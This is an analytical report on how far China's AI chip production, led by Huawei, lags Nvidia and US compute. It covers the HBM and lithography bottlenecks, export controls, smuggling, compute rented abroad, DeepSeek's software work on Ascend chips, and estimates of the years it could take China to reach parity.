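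In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of HBM. Until then, Huawei could buy HBM abroad for its AI chips even if it made the logic dies at home. One estimate for 2025 was that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked HBM. To replace those imports, CXMT has to learn to stack and connect DRAM dies as well as make them. Jo describes HBM as the part of the memory business where Korea's lead is largest.

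These dates fit SMIC's record, in which its lag was steady up to 7 nanometres and then grew. They do not prove that the controls caused the change, because Intel also struggled for years to get past this point, although it could buy EUV machines when it needed them.

### Can China make its own lithography machines?

The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna began mass production of immersion DUV machines in July 2026, according to a source cited in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (The Straits Times, 2026). The plan is for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong as the first customers, according to *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026).

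Only a month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected China not to make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, treats the announcement as an embarrassment for the forecasters, which seems premature. ASML makes about 130 machines a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*), so even 20 would be only 15% as many. Nobody has yet shown how well the Chinese machines work in a factory. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 as the date for a viable Chinese machine that can make 7-nanometre chips. The same article notes that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion lithography needs, so a domestic machine would still depend on imported chemicals.

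EUV is much further off. According to Jo's article on Korean memory, China has completed a prototype machine and aims to make working chips with it by 2028, while analysts expect commercial production nearer 2030. No Chinese EUV prototype is known to have produced a working chip.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a prototype EUV light source, one of the hardest parts of an EUV machine to build. The company claims that 90% of the components are Chinese and that mass production could begin in three to five years. But the source produces only 15 watts, according to Li (2026) in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, while ASML's production machines use about 250 watts or more. Each wafer needs a certain amount of light, so exposing one at 15 watts takes roughly 17 times as long as at 250. The source also has to run reliably for months, and a complete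 machine needs extremely precise mirrors and moving stages.

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China could build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. Ahn has yet to hear of any factory using the less advanced DUV machine that China announced several years ago for mass production.

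## How large is the gap now, and what causes it?

Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about a seventh of the rated speed of Nvidia's, and Huawei produces about 1/25 as much compute a year. The United States has about five times as much installed AI compute as China, or seven to eight times as much excluding compute that China rents abroad. Huawei's chips are slow largely because SMIC cannot pack transistors as tightly as TSMC or make large dies with few defects. Huawei makes few chips because China produces very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM). All three gaps would be wider without foreign chips and parts, which account for most of the compute that Chinese companies use.

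### One chip

The B300 does 6.75 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per second as the Ascend 950, but its advantage is smaller on other measures and smaller still per dollar. The 950DT, the version with faster memory, has no authoritative price, so Epoch AI assumes about $20,000, compared with roughly $40,000 for a B300.

| Measure | B300 | Ascend 950DT | Gap per chip | Gap per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
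| 4-bit operations per second | 13.5 quadrillion | 2 quadrillion | 6.75× | 3.4× |
| 8-bit operations per second | 5 quadrillion | 1 quadrillion | 5× | 2.5× |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 8 terabytes | 4 terabytes | 2× | None |

Which of these matters most depends on the job. A model first processes the whole prompt at once, in a stage called prefill that is mostly arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time, in a stage called decode. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token, so decode depends more on bandwidth. On paper, a company buying chips for decode would therefore get about as much for its money from Huawei as from Nvidia. In practice it would get less, because Huawei's software is worse and, as Cottier and Bye point out, its chips are less energy-efficient. But export controls keep the B300 out of China, so a Chinese company that wants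 to own its chips usually cannot buy it.

The 950DT has about the same bandwidth as Nvidia's H100 from 2022 and half its arithmetic speed. It counts as 0.5 H100-equivalents (H100e), compared with about 0.76 for Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C. The comparison is rough, because the 910C does not natively support 8-bit arithmetic and Epoch AI rates it by its 16-bit speed. Still, the 950DT has 40% less logic area than the 910C, and many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC.

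Nvidia's lead also comes partly from logic area. The B300 has two logic dies near the maximum size, giving it roughly twice the logic area of a 950. The remaining factor of about three at 4-bit precision comes from denser transistors, better-designed arithmetic units, higher clock speeds and a larger power supply.

### Why Huawei makes its dies small

Huawei probably shrank its dies to improve yield. In Epoch AI's example of a phone chip with a 70% yield, the defect density is

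D = −ln(0.70) / 137 ≈ 0.0026 per square millimetre

or about one defect in every 384 square millimetres. An 800-square-millimetre die has to avoid about two defects on average, so halving the defects would help large dies most.

| Die area | Yield in the example | Yield with half as many defects |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone chip) | 70% | 84% |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35% | 59% |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 18% | 42% |
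| 800 mm² (close to Nvidia's) | 12% | 35% |

If Huawei built a chip from two 800-square-millimetre dies, it would have twice the logic area of a 950. But each wafer would yield only about a third as much working silicon, so Huawei could make only about a sixth as many chips from the same number of wafers. Unless SMIC reduces its defects, narrowing the gap per chip would therefore widen the gap in volume. The 70% yield is an assumption, since SMIC does not publish its yields, but large dies have lower yields than small ones at any defect density.

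### One year's production

Epoch AI's median estimates are that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million, or about 4× as many. The average Nvidia chip also has 6.6× the computing power of the average Huawei chip, at 3.9 H100 equivalents compared with 0.59. Nvidia's average is above the B300's 2.5 because its 2026 output includes Rubin, its next generation. Together, these differences produce a 26× gap in the total computing power of the chips each company will make, which *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) rounds to 25×.

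The 1.5 million consist of four groups, which differ mainly in where their memory comes from. The last column shows the number of units multiplied by each chip's H100e rating.

| Chip | Memory | Units | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly from a stockpile | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
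| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The 200× gap on domestic HBM counts only the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, so it overstates the gap Huawei would face if it lost all foreign memory. Huawei could still make the 950PR, whose memory resembles the LPDDR used in phones and could come from CXMT. With those chips included, Huawei's output on Chinese memory is about 500,000 H100e, and the gap is about 46×. But the 950PR is suited mainly to prefill, so much of that compute would be of little use for decode.

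Other forecasters disagree about the number of chips more than about Huawei's share of compute. McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce only 4% of Nvidia's compute in 2026, even if it made 2 million chips, an assumption he considered very aggressive. Epoch AI's median estimate is just under 4%, and the share reaches only 6% at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 were further apart. Some put it at about 200,000 chips, while Epoch AI puts it at 800,000 and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) at 805,000. Analysts disagreed partly about how much foreign memory Huawei had left. Patel and colleagues, of the chip research company SemiAnalysis, expected Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 if smuggling stopped. They did not think slower memory was suitable for leading models, but Huawei chose to use it for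 half of its chips.

### Why HBM is the bottleneck

Epoch AI splits the 200× gap on domestic HBM into two factors:

73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips pair each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much compute.

The 73 reflects both how many wafers go into HBM and how many working stacks they yield. CXMT started the year with about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM, and SemiAnalysis expects it to reach 30,000 by year-end. Huawei gets perhaps three-quarters of CXMT's output, plus everything from XMC, a smaller Chinese producer. Nvidia takes about half of the world's HBM.

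A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so most of CXMT's growth in 2026 comes too late to add to that year's output of finished chips. Epoch AI allows for this delay and treats the 30,000 wafers as the year-end rate, not the average. Together these assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's domestic output by a factor of four, which raises the gap from about 50× to 200×. They seem reasonable for a factory expanding so quickly, but the 200× figure describes only the first year of serious production and is a poor guide to what China can make once its lines are running.

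The 2.7 figure results partly from the yield problem. If memory is scarce, Huawei should want as much logic as possible for each gigabyte, which means larger dies or more of them, and either option uses more of SMIC's wafers.

The 71× gap in memory bandwidth on domestic HBM comes entirely from the shortage of memory, because Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's. Huawei probably uses stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve in its first 950DTs. These hold a third less data but, according to Huawei's specifications, move it just as fast. If we count all four groups of chips, Nvidia's total bandwidth is about 18 times Huawei's, so Huawei's 2026 output looks somewhat better for decode than the 25× gap in arithmetic suggests.

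Patel and colleagues argued that HBM, rather than logic dies, was the main constraint. They estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that 20,000 would be more than enough for millions of Ascend dies. They calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, but only about 300,000 with CXMT's memory alone. They also noted that in trade talks China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC. This is good evidence that Chinese officials thought HBM was the scarcest input in the short run. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because SMIC's older process would still limit the performance of every chip.

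### Stockpiled memory and Taiwanese dies

Huawei made most of its AI chips up to 2025 with foreign parts. China bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American export controls took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline, according to Patel and colleagues.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks. A 910C uses eight stacks and the older 910B uses four, and about a fifth of stacks are lost in packaging. On those assumptions, Huawei had used about 7.6 million stacks by the end of 2025. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory smuggled in 2025 left it with enough for another 150,000, which gives the 430,000 in the table above. Epoch AI expects this supply to run out in 2026.

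The smuggling figure is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI looked at two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly supply China, treated any unusual rise in their revenue as smuggling, and divided that rise by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

The other crucial part was about 2.9 million logic dies that Huawei got from TSMC through a front company. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two, so the 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs that ChinaTalk counts in China's stock needed about 1.9 million dies. TSMC's dies could have covered all of them, though SMIC made some too. Huawei's past production is therefore weak evidence of what SMIC and CXMT can do together. The Ascend 950 is a better test because it relies much more on SMIC.

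### The installed stock

ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e divides into four sources, with very different margins of error.

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |

About two-thirds of the total comes from foreign chips. Huawei's chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese companies, and nine smaller designers account for the rest. The smaller designers had sold about 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei, but their chips average only 0.17 H100e each. Alibaba's chip division is the largest of them, with 470,000 chips equivalent to 70,500 H100e, followed by Cambricon with 44,000 H100e.

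These companies matter more as rivals for memory than as a source of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, so including the others would raise Chinese output in 2026 to only about 1.1 million H100e. Nvidia's American competitors, such as Google and AMD, add more than that to the American total. If Nvidia accounts for two-thirds of new compute, as it did of the world's stock at the end of 2025, American designers together supply about 30 times as much new compute as Chinese designers.

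Two other methods support ChinaTalk's total. A companion article also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, by working backwards from how much compute Chinese AI companies need to train and run their models. Totals published by Chinese officials appear to cover only data centres in China. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to an official speech that gives 1,590 quintillion operations per second at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it is about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are not rented abroad.

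*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official total of 788 quintillion operations per second for June 2025, which would mean that China's compute had doubled in six months. The market research company IDC had forecast growth of about a third. The June total and the official total from six months earlier may not count the same things, so the comparison needs some caution.

### The largest sites

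National totals do not show how much compute one company can use for a single training run. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate the size of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on each roof, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. To judge whether a building was running, they looked for signs such as moving fans and water vapour over the cooling towers. They assumed that each building held the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened.

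Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation. Together these amount to 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

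The gap between the largest sites is therefore about 14×, compared with 5× to 8× for the national stock. The lag is about two years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* has the site reaching 81,000 H100e in August 2026, and a Google data centre held the world record with 80,000 in August 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since then, so a 14× gap is a lag of about 27 months, close to the two years between those dates. At the ends of the 90% range, the lag would be 21 or 35 months.

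### Chips bought legally and smuggled

Most of the AI chips China imported legally were ones Nvidia had redesigned to stay just within American rules. The October 2022 rules covered only chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast networking, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower networking but nearly the same arithmetic speed as the originals. The United States tightened the rules a year later, and Nvidia switched to the H20, whose arithmetic is much slower. The United States stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025.

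The United States then loosened its policy on 15 January 2026. It now reviews licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The processing power exported may not exceed half of what goes to US customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. That limit is high enough for legal imports to become China's largest source of compute. ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its count because none had been confirmed.

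Smuggling is much harder to count. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses an estimate from CNAS, a Washington think tank, of 140,000 chips, with a 90% range from 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk's own simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e. The median rose to 312,000 after news emerged of a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Since one case raised the estimate by 30%, undiscovered ones could raise it much further. Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones, because Nvidia does not repair them.

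### Compute rented abroad

Chinese companies could rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes how the United States already required a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. But a Malaysian or American company could buy the same chips and sell Chinese customers time on them. Most of this rented compute is in Southeast Asia, and it includes some of Nvidia's newest chips.

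ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use overseas data centres for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This argument is weak because training chips exchange most of their data with each other inside the data centre, so the distance to the customer should matter little. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

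Renting can also hide smuggling. Croucher (2026) reports in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia compute to Chinese customers, has been under investigation over whether its chips ended up in China, which it denies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, directly covers renting compute. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, though this restriction exempts systems that recommend products or posts. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of smuggling is high, unless the buyer is American and the seller reports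 the sale.

The threshold for "significant" is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, less than 1% of Horinger. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between data centres that function as one system. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* relayed a report that Nvidia had asked operators to keep Chinese customers below half of their business, which would have been a far looser limit.

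Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The government will decide case by case, so nobody yet knows how much rented compute China will lose. If China lost all of it, ChinaTalk's total for China would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e. The gap in stock would widen from about 5× to 8×, assuming the United States has 72% of the world's 20 million H100e. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, that would add four to five months to China's lag.

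## Does China's reserved market for AI chips make up for export controls?

China's reserved market has not made up for export controls so far. Chinese companies can already sell about as many AI chips as they can make, so reserving more of the market for them adds almost nothing to this year's output. The extra revenue can help pay for factories, but export controls limit what those factories can buy. Captive customers have helped more with software. DeepSeek once failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, but now uses them to run its models for users.

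### Rules, plans and pressure

China's published purchasing rules cover what the state buys. In December 2023 two ministries told government departments to use only "safe and reliable" processors, and the approved list had no foreign suppliers, according to Fortune (2024). On 26 May 2026 two state evaluation centres added a category for AI chips in a notice that DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* identifies as the second "Safety and Reliability Evaluation Results" of 2026.

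The notice lists nine chips from seven Chinese companies. Huawei's two entries are the Ascend 310 and 910. The list leaves out Huawei's newest chip, the 950, and every chip from Cambricon, one of China's best-known AI chip designers (Li, 2026, *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*).

The press had described a similar list five months earlier. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List* relays a Financial Times report that the industry ministry had approved AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon for government buyers. The ministry did not comment, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*. Either there are two lists or the earlier report was partly wrong about Cambricon. The May notice is better evidence because the centres published it.

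Much of the demand for AI chips comes from private internet companies, and the evidence that the government restricts their choices is weaker. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) cites unnamed market sources who say that Beijing is pressing AI companies directly to use more local chips. That fits the government's plan for electronics manufacturing in 2025 and 2026, which promotes replacing imported semiconductors with Chinese ones (*2025-2026 Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing*, translated by CSET).

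In September 2026 China's industry ministry published a five-year plan to raise "intelligent computing" capacity from the current 2,185 quintillion operations per second to 9,800 quintillion by 2030, according to eHangzhou's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). OODA Loop's *China targets fourfold boost in AI computing capacity by 2030* adds that the ministry wants some clusters to have 100,000 or more chips.

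The target is modest by industry standards. Capacity was 1,590 quintillion at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow about 6.2-fold in five years to reach the target of 9,800 quintillion. That is 44% a year, while the world's stock has more than tripled each year since 2022. If the figures refer to 16-bit arithmetic, the target is about 10 million H100e, less than half of what Nvidia will probably produce in 2026. China may well beat the target, since capacity grew by 37% between the end of 2025 and the plan's publication.

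The plan's 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) of investment covers information infrastructure in general, and is up only slightly from 3.7 trillion for the previous five years. None of the plan's 13 main targets sets a share for domestic chips.

An explicit quota appears only in a draft. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) relays a June Bloomberg report on a proposal by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency. China would spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres, mostly run by the state companies China Mobile and China Telecom. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed, so the quota should be treated as something officials were considering rather than as a rule. The draft's 2 trillion yuan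 may overlap with the adopted plan's 3.8 trillion, so adding them could double-count spending.

### How much of the market is already Chinese?

Every estimate shows foreign suppliers losing market share, but the estimates measure different things. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) collects several, and *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports another from the research firm TrendForce.

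| Estimate | Foreign share in 2025 | Foreign share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped, Nvidia and AMD | 59% | No figure |
| Bernstein, Nvidia only | 40% | 8% |
| TrendForce in June, AI servers | 34% | 21% |
| TrendForce in August, AI chips | No figure | 10% |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that the company's market share in China was "zero". That was true of official sales of new chips, though some Nvidia chips still arrive unofficially. Eric Xu of Huawei says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but Huawei admits that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

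Chinese companies can gain market share without China getting more chips. In 2025 Chinese buyers received about 4 million AI chips, of which Chinese companies supplied about 1.6 million. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026. If shipments of all Chinese AI chips grew by 83%, they would reach about 3 million. If that were 90% of the market, the total would be about 3.3 million chips, fewer than in 2025.

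China's new compute may still have increased, because many of the Nvidia chips in the 2025 figure were probably H20s, which are slow at arithmetic. But part of the rise in the Chinese share is due to the loss of imports.

### Do the controls help Huawei?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that export controls give Huawei a protected market. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy Ascend chips instead, which gives Huawei revenue, production experience and customers who adapt their software to its products. The argument resembles the case for China's battery whitelist, except that here the US government provides some of the protection. According to a Chinese research centre's weekly bulletin, Huang also said in April 2026 that controls could hardly hold back China's computing power. Nvidia would profit from selling to China, but that does not make the argument wrong.

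McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks supply is the main limit, so foreign chips would add to China's compute without displacing many Chinese ones. In McGuire's scenario, Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these would provide about 3 million H100e, more than three times Huawei's expected output for the year. That would also slightly exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute that Chinese companies own or rent. McGuire calculates that China could not make that much compute in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

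Huawei seems to have sold every AI chip it could make in 2025, while Nvidia was still the market leader. Huawei shipped about 812,000 chips, and estimates of its production are 800,000 and 805,000. Chinese buyers took 2.2 million Nvidia chips in the same year. This is rough evidence that competition from Nvidia was not holding Huawei back, since Huawei should otherwise have had trouble selling its chips.

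The test has two weaknesses. The estimates of production and shipments may share sources. Also, the Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy, the H20, was weak and available only until April. Unlimited sales of Nvidia's best chips would have put more pressure on Huawei, at least on its prices.

It is also unclear how much of the protection from foreign chips comes from American controls. The United States began to consider licences for H200s case by case in January 2026, yet Nvidia made no official shipments of new AI chips to China in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware says both American controls and pressure from Beijing caused the shift to Chinese suppliers. China had earlier refused H20s, though McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. If Beijing keeps foreign chips out, relaxing the American controls would neither expose Huawei to much competition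 nor give China 3 million H200s.

### What extra demand can and cannot buy

In the short run, a chipmaker's sales are limited by demand or production capacity, whichever is smaller. Huawei is short of HBM, so more orders cannot raise its output much within the year. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found that Huawei sorts its logic dies and memory by quality and pairs weaker dies with weaker memory. This lets it sell chips that miss the full specification, which makes sense when parts are scarce.

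The draft data-centre network would cost about $59 billion a year and add a lot of demand. If half of that money went on chips and Chinese companies supplied 80% of them, it could pay for about 1.2 million Ascend 950DTs a year at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000. Huawei will probably make about 320,000 in 2026. The 50% share for chips is only an assumption, but even a 10% share could pay for about 240,000, three-quarters of Huawei's likely 2026 output.

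Over several years, revenue from a reserved market can pay for new production capacity. Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to AI Brief (2026), a weak source because it is an unsigned newsletter. The $4.5 billion increase is more than half the average amount China's Big Fund for chips has raised per year since 2014. Reliable orders also make new production lines less risky for SMIC, which makes Huawei's logic dies, and CXMT, which makes memory.

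But both companies need equipment that they cannot freely buy, just as Brazil's computer makers could not get good components. So although the controls on chips send Huawei customers, the controls on equipment limit how many it can serve.

China's position also looks poor on two other conditions for a reserved market to work. The leader's head start is already enormous, since Nvidia's output for 2026 alone equals about 26 years of Huawei's at this year's rate. The home market is also fairly small. McGuire reported in December 2025 that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones. At a learning rate of 20% and with no spillovers, a follower whose market is a seventh of the leader's ends up with costs about 1.9 times as high (7^0.32). McGuire thinks the chip shortage is the main reason Chinese companies invest so little, which implies that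 the Chinese market would be larger if there were more chips to buy.

For the chip controls to backfire, protection would have to lead Huawei to make more extra compute than the controls keep out. Suppose open trade would bring China 3 million H100e a year, and Huawei's output would grow by 50% a year from 880,000 H100e despite that competition. Protection would then give China more compute over the next three years only if it raised Huawei's growth to about 118% a year. Over five years, 76% a year would be enough.

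The case for chip controls is therefore strongest over short periods. It weakens if imports would have been small, or if protection speeds up Huawei's growth much. So far there is little sign of a large effect on growth, because memory and manufacturing limit it.

### Software, where captive users help most

Better software can get more work out of existing chips. Developers program Nvidia's chips with a platform called CUDA, and Huawei's Ascend chips with an equivalent called CANN, first released in 2018. Both platforms include compilers and libraries of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. A developer that moves from Nvidia to Ascend has to rewrite or retune many kernels and change how its chips exchange data.

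DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire, although its rated speed is about 80% of the H100's. Better software could get at most a third more work out of each 910C, and less if some of the shortfall comes from the hardware, as it may.

Epoch AI describes how leading AI companies helped Nvidia improve its software. They pushed its chips hard enough to expose bottlenecks, which Nvidia then fixed in its software and its next chips. Huawei could benefit from a similar feedback loop, because export controls push demanding users towards its Ascend chips and a shortage of compute gives them good reason to tune their code. Chinese developers also tend to publish their work, so one company's improvements can help the others.

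DeepSeek's history suggests this is happening. After failing to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it went back to Nvidia but kept working with Huawei's hardware. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. On 1 December it published DeepInfer, the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips. These chips already handle substantial customer traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

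The performance figures, from a two-hour period, are good. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that inputs averaged 98,440 tokens, the median wait for the first output token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. Caching explains much of the short wait. DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input tokens, for example from earlier in the same conversation, so the chips processed only about 2,800 new ones for an average request.

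DeepSeek also calculates that each chip brings in about 118 yuan ($17) an hour at its off-peak prices. At that rate, a $20,000 chip would earn back its price in about seven weeks of continuous use, not counting electricity, servers and networking. If other developers can get similar results, many would want the chips even without government pressure.

Analysts disagree about how good Huawei's software is. Shan and Patel, who tested a 950PR, call its ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI judges that CANN is still years behind CUDA. They may disagree partly because they have different users in mind. DeepSeek's unusually skilled engineers can write their own kernels, while ordinary developers depend more on what Huawei provides.

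Training is also harder than serving a finished model, because a fault in one chip can interrupt thousands of others. There has been some progress here too since the R2 attempt. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists five models trained on Chinese chips and reports that more Chinese developers are trying to move earlier stages of training onto those chips.

Huang's argument is strongest on software, because DeepSeek's expertise used to help Nvidia. The investor Kai-Fu Lee says Huang once visited DeepSeek to ask its engineers for advice and they suggested changes to Nvidia's chip design, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026). The visit was probably around 2024. Export controls have since given DeepSeek a reason to do the same kind of work for Huawei. Shan and Patel describe an exchange in which Huawei gets a leading developer to prove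 its chips and DeepSeek gets compute it cannot buy elsewhere.

### Chinese buyers still want Nvidia

DeepSeek has not abandoned Nvidia. TechNode notes that DeepInfer also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Supporting both companies' chips makes it easier for DeepSeek to move work to Huawei, but also to move it back to Nvidia.

Other Chinese developers use more domestic chips than before, but Epoch AI finds that they still choose Nvidia when they can get it. Many also rent Nvidia chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, which suggests that Ascend chips are worse for their purposes or hard to obtain. An analysis relayed by the Chinese investor news service 中财网, *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), predicts that companies will serve models on Ascend and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Huawei's chips would then add indirectly to China's supply of training compute, even if nobody trains on them.

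The preference for Nvidia may extend to the state sector. In November 2026 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, a public university, had bought several H200s despite the American controls. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she was "not aware of the specific situation", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

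## When could the gap close?

On current trends, Huawei will not match Nvidia's yearly output of compute by 2030. When it could catch up after that depends mainly on how much faster it can increase its output than Nvidia, and much less on the exact size of today's gap.

### Years to parity

Suppose that the leader's output grows by a factor g_L every year and the follower's by g_F. The gap then shrinks each year by a factor of g_F / g_L. Setting the total reduction over T years equal to the gap and taking logarithms gives

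years to parity = ln(gap) / (ln g_F − ln g_L)

If the follower grows no faster than the leader, it never catches up. The table starts from the 25× gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's production in 2026.

| Follower's yearly growth | Leader grows 1.5× | Leader grows 2.1× | Leader grows 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 11.2 years | Never | Never |
| 2.5× | 6.3 years | 18.5 years | Never |
| 3× | 4.6 years | 9.0 years | 17.7 years |
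| 4× | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 6.8 years |

The middle column uses the growth rate Epoch AI expects for Nvidia until 2028. The last column uses the rate at which new AI computing capacity has grown worldwide since 2024. A follower that triples its output every year needs nine years to catch up if the leader grows 2.1-fold a year, but less than five if the leader slows to 1.5-fold.

One-off gains help less than faster growth. A follower growing 3× a year against the leader's 2.1× would reach parity about two years sooner if it doubled its output once, for example by fixing its yields. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) asks whether China could make up for its older chipmaking processes if SMIC doubled its wafer production and Huawei used more advanced packaging. By this arithmetic, doubling production would shorten the nine years to parity by about two.

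Huawei is currently growing too slowly to catch up. Patel and colleagues count 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, 653,000 of them 910Cs. In total, these chips equal about 550,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates 880,000 H100e for 2026, which would be only 1.6 times as much.

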